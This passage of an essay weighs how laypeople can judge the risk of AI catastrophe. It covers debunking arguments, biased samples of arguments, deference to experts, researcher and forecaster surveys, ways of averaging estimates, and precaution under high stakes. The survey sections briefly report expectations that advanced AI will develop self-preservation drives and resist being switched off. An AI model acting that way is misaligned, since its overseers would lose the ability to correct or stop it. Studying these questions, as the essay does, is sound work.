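An argument from a belief's origin is a debunking argument, rather than the genetic fallacy, if the origin shows that the person would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, calls such beliefs insensitive. He imagines someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author was writing fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The author would have written the same words whatever was happening there, so the book has a Bayesian likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stop believing it.

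The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. An off-track cause debunks a belief only if it excludes causes that do track the truth. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease gave him those views, he might then have found good reasons for them and kept believing them for those reasons. If Colin first worried about AI because of a film and later studied how AI systems behave, the film's influence gives little reason to doubt what he believes now.

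As Kahane and Korman both say, a successful debunking argument shows that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. It also matters less to people who can check the reasons for themselves. Suppose a mathematician publishes a proof only for the prize money. Another mathematician can follow the proof and ignore her motive, but someone who can't follow it has to take her word and should consider her motive. On AI, Ruth is often like the person who can't follow the proof.

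### A skewed sample of arguments

In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere made a different argument based on where arguments come from. He argued that if people put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for AI risk than arguments against it, readers will see a skewed sample of the existing arguments, even if everyone involved is honest and reasons well.

Suppose 90 researchers look for arguments that AI poses a serious risk and 10 look for arguments that it doesn't. Each has a 40 per cent chance of finding a convincing argument if their side is right, and a 20 per cent chance if it is wrong. On average, Ruth will then meet this many convincing arguments:

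| | For serious risk | Against serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| If the risk is serious | 36 | 2 |
| If the risk isn't serious | 18 | 4 |

She will meet far more arguments for the risk in either case. If she finds 18 for it and 4 against, and assumes that the two groups were the same size, she will conclude that the risk is serious, although she should expect exactly this result if it isn't.

Comparing only the best argument from each side still favors the side with more arguments. If persuasiveness were purely a matter of chance, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, the best of 90 arguments would score about 99 on average and the best of 10 about 91.

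Ruth shouldn't ignore all 18 arguments. If she knows the sizes of the groups, she can correct for the imbalance by comparing their success rates. If 90 worried people produced 18 arguments and 10 sceptics produced 4, the rates are 20 and 40 per cent, which favours the sceptics. If the groups produced 36 and 2 arguments instead, the rates are reversed and favour the worried people. The arguments still contain information after this correction, so she should discount them only partly.

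She can also look for the missing arguments, for example by asking capable people with no stake in the answer to spend a month trying to refute the case for AI risk. If they found little, the shortage of sceptical arguments would be better evidence that few good ones exist. AI Impacts did part of this work when it published 20 counterarguments to its own list.

Nobody knows how large the two groups are, and the imbalance may have shrunk since 2023, because companies that sell AI have good reason to look for reassuring arguments. The imbalance a person encounters also depends on where they get their information. Koçak and colleagues found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, so its listeners hear far fewer than nine warnings for every reassurance. Across all the AI topics in the study, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises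 than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Pessimists may have put more work into their arguments, or they may just have felt that they had more to explain.

The effort people put into studying a claim can depend on whether it is true. Many more scientists study the harms of smoking than its benefits, partly because the early evidence pointed to harm. If some people started working on AI risk because they examined the question and found the danger plausible, their numbers are weak evidence of that danger, and Ruth would be wrong to correct for them completely.

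### AI doom as a religious story

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that fears about AI follow the same plot as religious stories about the end of the world. The plot has six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the corrupt world is people's imperfect bodies, the suffering is mass unemployment, and the rescuer is whoever works out how to align a superintelligence with human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

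This is a debunking argument, and resemblance alone doesn't establish its causal premise, that religious stories explain the belief. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a finding that people who grew up with those stories are more likely to fear AI than equally well-informed people who didn't. Thelot doesn't offer evidence of this kind.

The resemblance also comes partly from how Thelot tells the story. Optimists promise that AI will free people from their bodies, but the fear of extinction comes mostly from pessimists, who don't expect a utopia afterwards.

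A bigger problem is that true warnings also fit the plot of prophecy, threat to survival and hoped-for rescue. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, their warning would have all three elements, and treating it as an ancient anxiety would be a terrible mistake. A writer for Religion News Service points to another parallel, that religious and AI prophecies are both conditional, since some people will survive if they are faithful or if developers align AI with human values. But a mechanic who says the brakes will fail unless someone replaces them is also making a conditional prediction. If true and false warnings are about equally likely to have these features, the features have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are little help in telling them apart.

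The parallel may still help explain why some versions of the story spread better than others. If people enjoy tales in which everything changes in a single day, Ruth should expect to hear that version more often than the evidence for it justifies. She could reasonably discount the sudden and dramatic details more than the general claim that powerful AI could be dangerous.

### George Eliot's machines

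In one chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator remembers a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He imagines that later machines will repair and reproduce themselves until natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people to build and feed them. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, the narrator admits that nobody really holds them.

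In an online discussion of the chapter, *AI Doomerism in 1879*, one commenter argued that if someone could foresee the main fears about AI long before machine learning existed, those fears can't depend deeply on its technical details. The commenter suggested that they may come from a feeling that artificial life is bad by default.

Another participant replied that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics, but that this doesn't show the Wright brothers lacked technical reasons for expecting theirs to fly. People can reach a conclusion for bad reasons first and good ones later. The participant added that people in the nineteenth century presumably also said machines could never be dangerous, because tools always obey their owners or because God would protect humanity. Anyone who dismisses modern fears because of the old ones should therefore dismiss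 modern reassurances too.

The first commenter then narrowed the claim to people who think that AI doom is likely. It takes little evidence to think that doom is possible, and someone in 1879 could have thought so. But if abstract reasoning supports a 5 per cent chance and someone now believes 95 per cent, most of that confidence must come from what they have learned since. If they would have said 95 per cent before modern AI existed, the technical details can't be the real reason.

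To go from a 5 to a 95 per cent probability of catastrophe, a person needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361. Anyone who claims that technical findings changed their mind this much should be able to say which findings were so much more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't.

One reply was that technical evidence might mainly show that powerful AI is coming soon. Suppose someone has always thought that AGI would have a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that there would be no such danger without it. If recent progress raises their probability of AGI within 20 years from 10 to 70 per cent, their probability of a catastrophe in that period rises from 6 to 42 per cent, even though they have learned nothing new about why AGI would be dangerous. The first commenter answered that people could always have expected AGI eventually. That is a valid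 objection to someone who has become more pessimistic about humanity's distant future, but not to someone talking about the next 20 years.

A good reason also doesn't have to be technical. As another participant said, a person who hears a flood is coming cares more about where the water is and the shape of the land than about hydrodynamics.

Eliot's narrator could have had the same worry whether or not AI would turn out to be dangerous, so his worry is almost no evidence that it is. A modern pessimist's worry may be better evidence, depending on what would have changed their mind. One moderately worried participant in the discussion said that the rise of language models had made them somewhat more optimistic, while the growing use of trial-and-error training on long tasks had made them somewhat more concerned. Evidence moved this person's view in both directions. Another said that no technical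 fact about current systems had moved them as much as the simple thought that building much smarter minds seems dangerous. It is fairer to accuse the second person of relying on intuition, though the simple thought might still be right.

Barnett and colleagues make a related complaint that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with an allegory or is a fictional story. Readers have reason to find the book unpersuasive if it offers parables where it needs data. But this complaint is about the book's evidence, and it would be just as strong if nobody had worried about machines before 2025.

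### The same tests for sceptics

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that a speculative bubble in AI has inflated fears of extinction. Money can also encourage people to play those fears down. Someone who sells AI chips would probably call AI safe whether or not it was, so his saying so is weak evidence, but other people can check any reasons he gives. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* describes AI researchers as well funded and generally optimistic about the benefits of their work, and lists biases that could make people underrate the danger, such as the illusion of control (the tendency to overestimate one's power over events).

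Wishful thinking is a form of motivated reasoning, the mostly unconscious tendency to believe what is comfortable or useful. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, describes a 2002 experiment in which Dawson and colleagues asked people to test a rule. When the rule implied that they might die early, about 50 per cent looked for counterevidence in the right way, compared with about 15 per cent otherwise. AI doom also implies that people might die early, so many people probably test it harder than they would good news. Their objections may still be sound. People who disliked the rule did better at the task, and a sceptic who wants AI doom to be false may find real mistakes in the case for it. However, the same sceptic may never look for mistakes in a reassuring argument.

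Professional identity can bias people in a similar way. An engineer who has built AI systems for twenty years may find it painful to think that her work is dangerous, and a safety researcher may find it just as painful to think that he has spent his career on a danger that doesn't exist. Herd suggests that some people also enjoy seeing themselves as willing to face doom. Knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from these biases. Herd cites a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge in which the people with the strongest political beliefs and the most knowledge averaged more than six hostile thoughts about each argument they disagreed with and about half a thought in its favour.

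These effects can compound. Herd estimates that bias often shifts people's judgement by roughly 10 per cent at a single stage of thinking, and identifies five stages where it can enter, from choosing how to frame a question to deciding whom to trust. If each stage made the evidence for a favoured view look 10 per cent stronger, it would end up looking about 60 per cent stronger. This figure is only an illustration, since no study has measured the combined effect.

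Unfamiliarity is the easiest of these explanations to test. If Ruth doubts AI risk only because she has never read the arguments, she would doubt it just as much if they were excellent. Some AI experts may be in the same position, because people can build AI systems without reading much about their long-term dangers. But Colin hasn't read the arguments either, so his belief is no better supported unless he has good reason to trust the scientists he follows.

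### When debunking works on both sides

Kahane notes that a belief and its opposite can both have debunking explanations. Suppose Ruth is 5 per cent confident that there is a serious chance of AI catastrophe. She thinks a researcher's warning is four times as likely if the chance is serious as if it isn't, and an executive's reassurance half as likely. Together they raise her confidence to about 10 per cent. She then learns that each would have made the same statement whatever the truth was. Neither statement is then evidence either way, so she should go back to 5 per cent.

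Total debunking like this is rare. If Ruth decides instead that the warning was only twice as likely and the reassurance 80 per cent as likely, she should end up at about 8 per cent. If Colin started at 60 per cent, he should end up at about 71 per cent after hearing the same two people.

Debunking both sides moves people towards their priors, but it doesn't make those priors a justification for blanket scepticism or blanket acceptance. Ruth can't argue from the pessimists' bias that AI is safe, nor can Colin argue from the sceptics' financial stake that it is dangerous.

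Ruth also has to be careful not to undermine her own prior. Kahane warns that people who discredit a few beliefs by explaining where they came from often overlook how many others the same explanation would undermine. If Ruth says that hope and fear drive all predictions about technologies nobody has built yet, her claim also applies to her own prediction that things will be fine.

Evidence is most likely to hold up when the speaker's motives don't explain it. Huang's commercial interest could explain his claim that there is no chance of the world ending by 2030. It less easily explains his remark that dismissing the fearful view is too simplistic, so Ruth should give that remark somewhat more weight, although he might only have been trying to sound reasonable. Similarly, Colin should take particular notice when a safety researcher whose job depends on the danger reports that a system passed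 a test the researcher expected it to fail.

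## Relying on experts instead of weighing the arguments

Ruth and Colin could also set the arguments aside and defer to people who know more about AI than they do. Deference means adopting a view because a more reliable judge holds it, and most people hold most of their scientific beliefs this way. For example, few people who believe that nuclear fusion powers the sun have checked the evidence themselves. Deference is probably the most respectable way to have an opinion about AI risk without examining the arguments.

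Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that deferring to experts is usually better than examining the arguments oneself. He compares three strategies for a layperson who faces a controversial question. Credulity means finding out what most experts think and believing it. Scepticism means suspending judgement at once. Critical thinking means gathering the arguments from all sides and judging them oneself, without giving any weight to expert endorsement. Few people would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself, even though textbooks recommend critical thinking.

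Huemer's main point is that experts are more reliable than a layperson's own reasoning. Someone who can use only one of two measuring devices, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, should use the more accurate one. If the experts agree, a layperson who thinks the question through will either reach their answer, and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong. If the experts disagree, Huemer recommends suspending judgement, because people with more knowledge and more time have failed to settle the question and she is unlikely to settle it herself.

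Deferring to experts works only if a layperson can tell who the experts are and the experts agree. She also needs a reason to think they are reliable, ideally a record of success, just as people trust a thermometer because someone has checked its readings against known temperatures.

Huemer makes an exception for cases where bias has kept experts from thinking a question through. But expert bias alone isn't enough to justify the exception, because ordinary people may be just as biased. Ruth may suspect that AI researchers don't want to believe their work is dangerous, but she doesn't want to believe it either.

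Vaidya objects in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* that critical thinking has value beyond its reliability, and ties that value to forming a "critical identity". That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but it doesn't make Ruth's answer about AI any more likely to be true. A more serious difficulty is that choosing whom to trust also takes critical thinking. This is manageable with doctors because hospitals and licensing boards have done most of the vetting, but nobody has done it for experts on AI risk.

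### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons when she defers to an authority. Preemptionists, such as Linda Zagzebski, think the authority's judgement should replace those reasons. Defenders of the total evidence view think she should add the judgement to the reasons she already has. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out both views to work out when people should trust AI systems, and favours the total evidence view.

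The case for replacing Ruth's opinion with the expert's is that if the expert is more reliable, mixing in her own opinion can only make the result worse. Huemer adds that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

Suppose Ruth has to choose between two answers that seem equally likely at first. The expert is right 80 per cent of the time, Ruth is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they agree, their answer has about an 86 per cent chance of being right. If they disagree, the expert's answer still has about a 73 per cent chance. Ruth should choose the expert's answer in both cases, so if she only needs an answer, she can ignore her own opinion. But her opinion matters if she needs to know how confident to be, and the dispute about AI risk is largely about that.

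Suppose two equally reliable experts give opposite answers. Their answers cancel out, so Ruth has only her own judgement, which is right 60 per cent of the time. On the total evidence view, her own reasons matter most when the experts disagree. Huemer would reply that their disagreement suggests the question is very hard, so she is probably right less than 60 per cent of the time. His reply seems correct for arguments about superintelligence, but not for simple facts she can look up.

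Replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment also has risks. The expert may not have considered something that Ruth knows. And if someone grows up in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, replacing all her reasons with those authorities' judgments would leave her with nothing that could reveal the mistake.

Lange recommends deferring by default, but withholding or reconsidering deference in any of these circumstances:

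- The question is outside the area in which the authority has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the authority is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The person has reasons that the authority has probably not considered.

Lange wrote these rules for AI systems, but they are sensible for human experts too. Nobody has proved reliable at predicting human extinction, and well-qualified people disagree about it, so Ruth and Colin have at least two reasons to hesitate.

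### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems learn and what those systems can do, so they are good judges of whether AI will become very powerful, but not necessarily of whether governments would notice a danger in time.

Safety researchers study the danger itself, and some give very high estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.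 But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to go into safety research.

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are the only candidates for experts to rely on whose predictions anyone has scored systematically. But most of those predictions were about events a few months away, such as elections. People who predict such events well may not be good at predicting what a new technology will do by 2100.

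Philosophers are practiced at finding gaps in arguments, but they rarely agree with each other, and most know little about how AI systems work. So each group is expert on only part of the question. Even an expert on the whole question might not know the probability, as Hinton admits about his own estimate.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those respondents.

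In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The researchers' answers varied widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Researchers were just as divided in the previous round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That round surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and 1,321 of them answered the same question about extinction. The middle 90 per cent of their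 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. A bigger problem for anyone who wants to defer to the researchers is that the wording of a question can change their answers enormously. They gave 2042 as the year when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be similar. The AI Impacts team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If it comes mainly from the wording, these researchers aren't much like Huemer's 80 per cent device.

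Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent, since someone can think a risk is that likely and still worry more about something else. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. In it, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. However, respondents could have taken "plausible" to mean almost any probability.

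The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more precise. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. These are the median estimates under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
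|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

To use this table, Ruth needs a view about how fast AI will improve. If she considers only these two possibilities, giving rapid progress a 30 per cent chance puts her estimate for 2100 at 4.4 per cent, and giving it a 70 per cent chance puts it at 7.6 per cent. She shouldn't simply copy the panel's view of progress, because in another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating how fast AI is improving. If so, she should give the second row more weight than the experts would. Such a mistake would also make their other forecasts somewhat less trustworthy, and those could be too high or too low.

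The same panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. Asked whether AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. So the superforecasters don't simply assume that nothing bad will happen.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, see how others reasoned and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts came from 37 countries and went through three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The study counted more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars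 in losses as catastrophic, so this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures.

The figure of 10 per cent recurs in three studies of expert opinion, but it refers to a different outcome in each, so it doesn't show that the experts agree. AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment with no time limit, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of more than 800 million people by 2100, and the Delphi study included disasters that might kill nobody.

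Asking a chatbot would make this mistake easier. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If Colin asked five chatbots and they all said 10 per cent, he would learn little more than from asking one.

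### What AI experts know about the arguments

Some experts may disagree because they haven't read the arguments either. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship.

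Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

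These clusters are tendencies, not strictly separate groups. Across the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of house fires and still want firefighters to worry about them.

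Field also asked how well the respondents knew four concepts from AI safety.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values | 33 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63 per cent | 21 per cent |
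| Coherent extrapolated volition: building AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77 per cent | 8 per cent |

Some of this may be unfamiliarity with jargon, since 43 per cent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory. And 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, although only 21 per cent knew much about instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting this.

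Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

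Field suggests that AI-risk scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If that were true, Colin could discount the sceptical experts as people who hadn't done the reading. But the correlation between familiarity and concern doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people concerned, since people who are already concerned have more reason to read about the subject.

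Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. Half of the worried researchers read the safety literature, as do a tenth of the others, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 180 readers, 100 are worried, or 56 per cent. Of the 820 who didn't read it, only 12 per cent are worried. The readers are more than four times as likely to be worried, although reading had no effect.

The safety researchers in Field's sample may account for part of the correlation. They know the concepts through their work, and most people choose that work only if they already think the problem is real. Similarly, astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but people don't generally take this as evidence for astrology.

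An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. Respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. They became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, and reading one short passage is very different from reading a literature, so the experiment doesn't show that the arguments are unpersuasive.

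### Eight weeks of argument

Earlier, in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had run an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It demanded much more of participants than a short passage does, and the results were published in 2024. Eleven participants were experts concerned about AI risk. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, were sceptical. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

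The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still more than 160 times at the end.

If careful people can spend two working weeks on the arguments and hardly change their minds, Ruth shouldn't expect to settle the question with an evening's reading. This supports Huemer's advice not to try. It also suggests that neither side has an argument that would convince any reasonable person who listened to it, which counts against claims that the case for or against doom is obvious.

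The study doesn't show that arguments about AI risk never change minds. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and many had thought about the subject before, so they may already have made up their minds about the best arguments. Randomly chosen intelligent people who had never considered the question might have changed their views much more.

The two groups also disagreed less than their headline figures suggest. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong, and how badly. Recognising this may not help them agree any time soon, however. Participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers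 would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

### Averaging 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent

Ruth could average the final estimates, which round to 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent, instead of picking a side. There is more than one way to average them.

The arithmetic mean is half their sum, or about 10 per cent. The geometric mean works with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.1 per cent is odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001. Ruth multiplies these and takes the square root:

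√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016

Odds of 0.016 are a probability of about 1.6 per cent, so two standard methods applied to the same two opinions give answers that differ by a factor of more than six.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if Ruth thinks that one group has the right probability and she has no idea which. Suppose she has two maps of a minefield and knows one is fake, but can't tell which. If one map puts the chance of a mine on her path at 20 per cent and the other puts it at almost nothing, she should act as though the chance were about 10 per cent. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks the concerned group's odds are too high and the sceptics' too low by a similar factor, which would be about 16 here.

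Extreme opinions can distort both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.16 per cent. If a single expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever everyone else thought. A few very confident pessimists, on the other hand, can raise the arithmetic mean a lot, which is partly why the mean in AI Impacts' survey is almost twice the median.

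Ruth could give more weight to whichever group she trusts more. If she trusts the sceptics three times as much because of their forecasting records, the arithmetic mean falls to about 5 per cent and the geometric mean to about 0.4 per cent. But then she is relying on her own judgement about experts, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary. If a "serious chance" means at least 5 per cent, her choice of method and weights can decide whether the experts' combined estimate reaches it.

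### What deference supports when experts disagree

Huemer advises suspending judgement when experts are divided, but experts can be divided about one claim and broadly agree about another. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient has six months or three years to live and still agree that he is seriously ill. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1 per cent or more, and about three-quarters put it at 25 per cent or less. Most therefore reject both the view that the danger is practically zero and the view that catastrophe is more likely than not. This gives Ruth and Colin some reason to reject both views too, though not a very strong one, because the researchers have no record of success on questions like this.

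Deferring to experts doesn't entitle Ruth to say that there is no serious chance of catastrophe. She can truthfully say that many well-informed people think the chance is small. The survey gives her little reason to change an estimate of 5 per cent, but she should raise an estimate of zero. Even if she suspends judgement, she shouldn't treat the risk as zero, just as a person who has no idea whether a mushroom is poisonous shouldn't eat it as though it were safe. One reader of Hanania's article suggested that some forecasters are optimistic because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, Ruth can't cite their optimism as a reason for governments to do nothing.

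Deferring to experts gives Ruth a fairly good excuse for not reading the arguments, at least if she only wants a more accurate estimate. People who know more than she does have read them and still disagree, so her verdict would add little.

Colin can call a serious chance of catastrophe a respectable expert opinion, but he can't say that experts have established it. Just over half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't support the stronger claim, because it gives no probability. If Colin puts the chance at 60 per cent, he is well above most of the researchers and should lower his estimate.

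Colin also can't justify a higher figure by deferring only to Hinton, or to the safety researchers who say 50 or 70 per cent, unless he has a reason to trust them more that doesn't depend on liking their answer. Ruth has the same problem if she defers only to LeCun. Someone who chooses experts by their conclusions is following her own opinion. To avoid this, Ruth and Colin could decide which groups count, and how much, before they look up what any of them think.

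## High stakes as a reason to accept or to investigate

Colin might answer that it doesn't matter which experts are right, because if AI could kill everyone, any chance that isn't negligible is enough, and nobody needs to weigh the arguments closely. But he has to say whether it is enough reason to believe a catastrophe is coming, to act to prevent one, or to find out how likely one is.

The severity of a possible AI catastrophe is not evidence that it will happen, and anyone who finds it more likely because it would be so terrible is making a mistake. A house worth two million pounds is no more likely to burn down than a similar house worth two hundred thousand, although its owner has more reason to insure it.

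High stakes can be a good reason to act, even for someone who thinks the danger unlikely. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat patients as possible heart attack victims even though many turn out to be fine, because sending a real victim home would be much worse. A doctor may keep a man in overnight even though she may well think he has indigestion. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

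### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

Price calls the principle "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation not to launch, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

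Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, taken from commercial aviation, where roughly 1 flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. Anyone who wants to dismiss the worry, expert or not, therefore needs an exceptionally strong case.

This is a convincing standard for ignoring a risk, but it would be far too strict for stopping a technology, because nobody could show that the next big advance in genetics has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to disaster.

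Price also says little about the harm a false alarm would do. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it's considerable. He told Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast, that lobbying about existential risk had caused a backlash against all AI regulation, which blocked needed rules on problems such as deepfake pornography and fraud. That seems overstated, since California's governor signed laws against deepfakes while vetoing the bill about catastrophic risk. But precautions do have downsides, and setting a low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't help us decide which precautions are worth taking.

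### Whether a 1 per cent chance is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a more careful version of Colin's argument in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). He is discussing how much people should care about the very distant future, but the reasoning also applies to AI. He uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

1. The stakes that matter for a decision are the expected stakes, averaged over every model of the world that deserves some credence.
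2. At least one credible model implies extremely high stakes. It doesn't have to be likely, and 1 per cent is enough.
3. No comparably credible model implies equally high stakes in the opposite direction, which would cancel out the first.
4. So the expected stakes are high, whatever the remaining models imply.

Suppose Ruth is 99 per cent confident in a model on which a safety measure would save one life, and 1 per cent confident in another on which it would save a million. The expected number of lives saved is about 10,001, and nearly all of them come from the model she thinks is wrong.

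Chappell builds on Toby Ord and colleagues' point that a calculated risk can be much smaller than the risk that the calculation is mistaken. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If 1 in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the physicists calculated.

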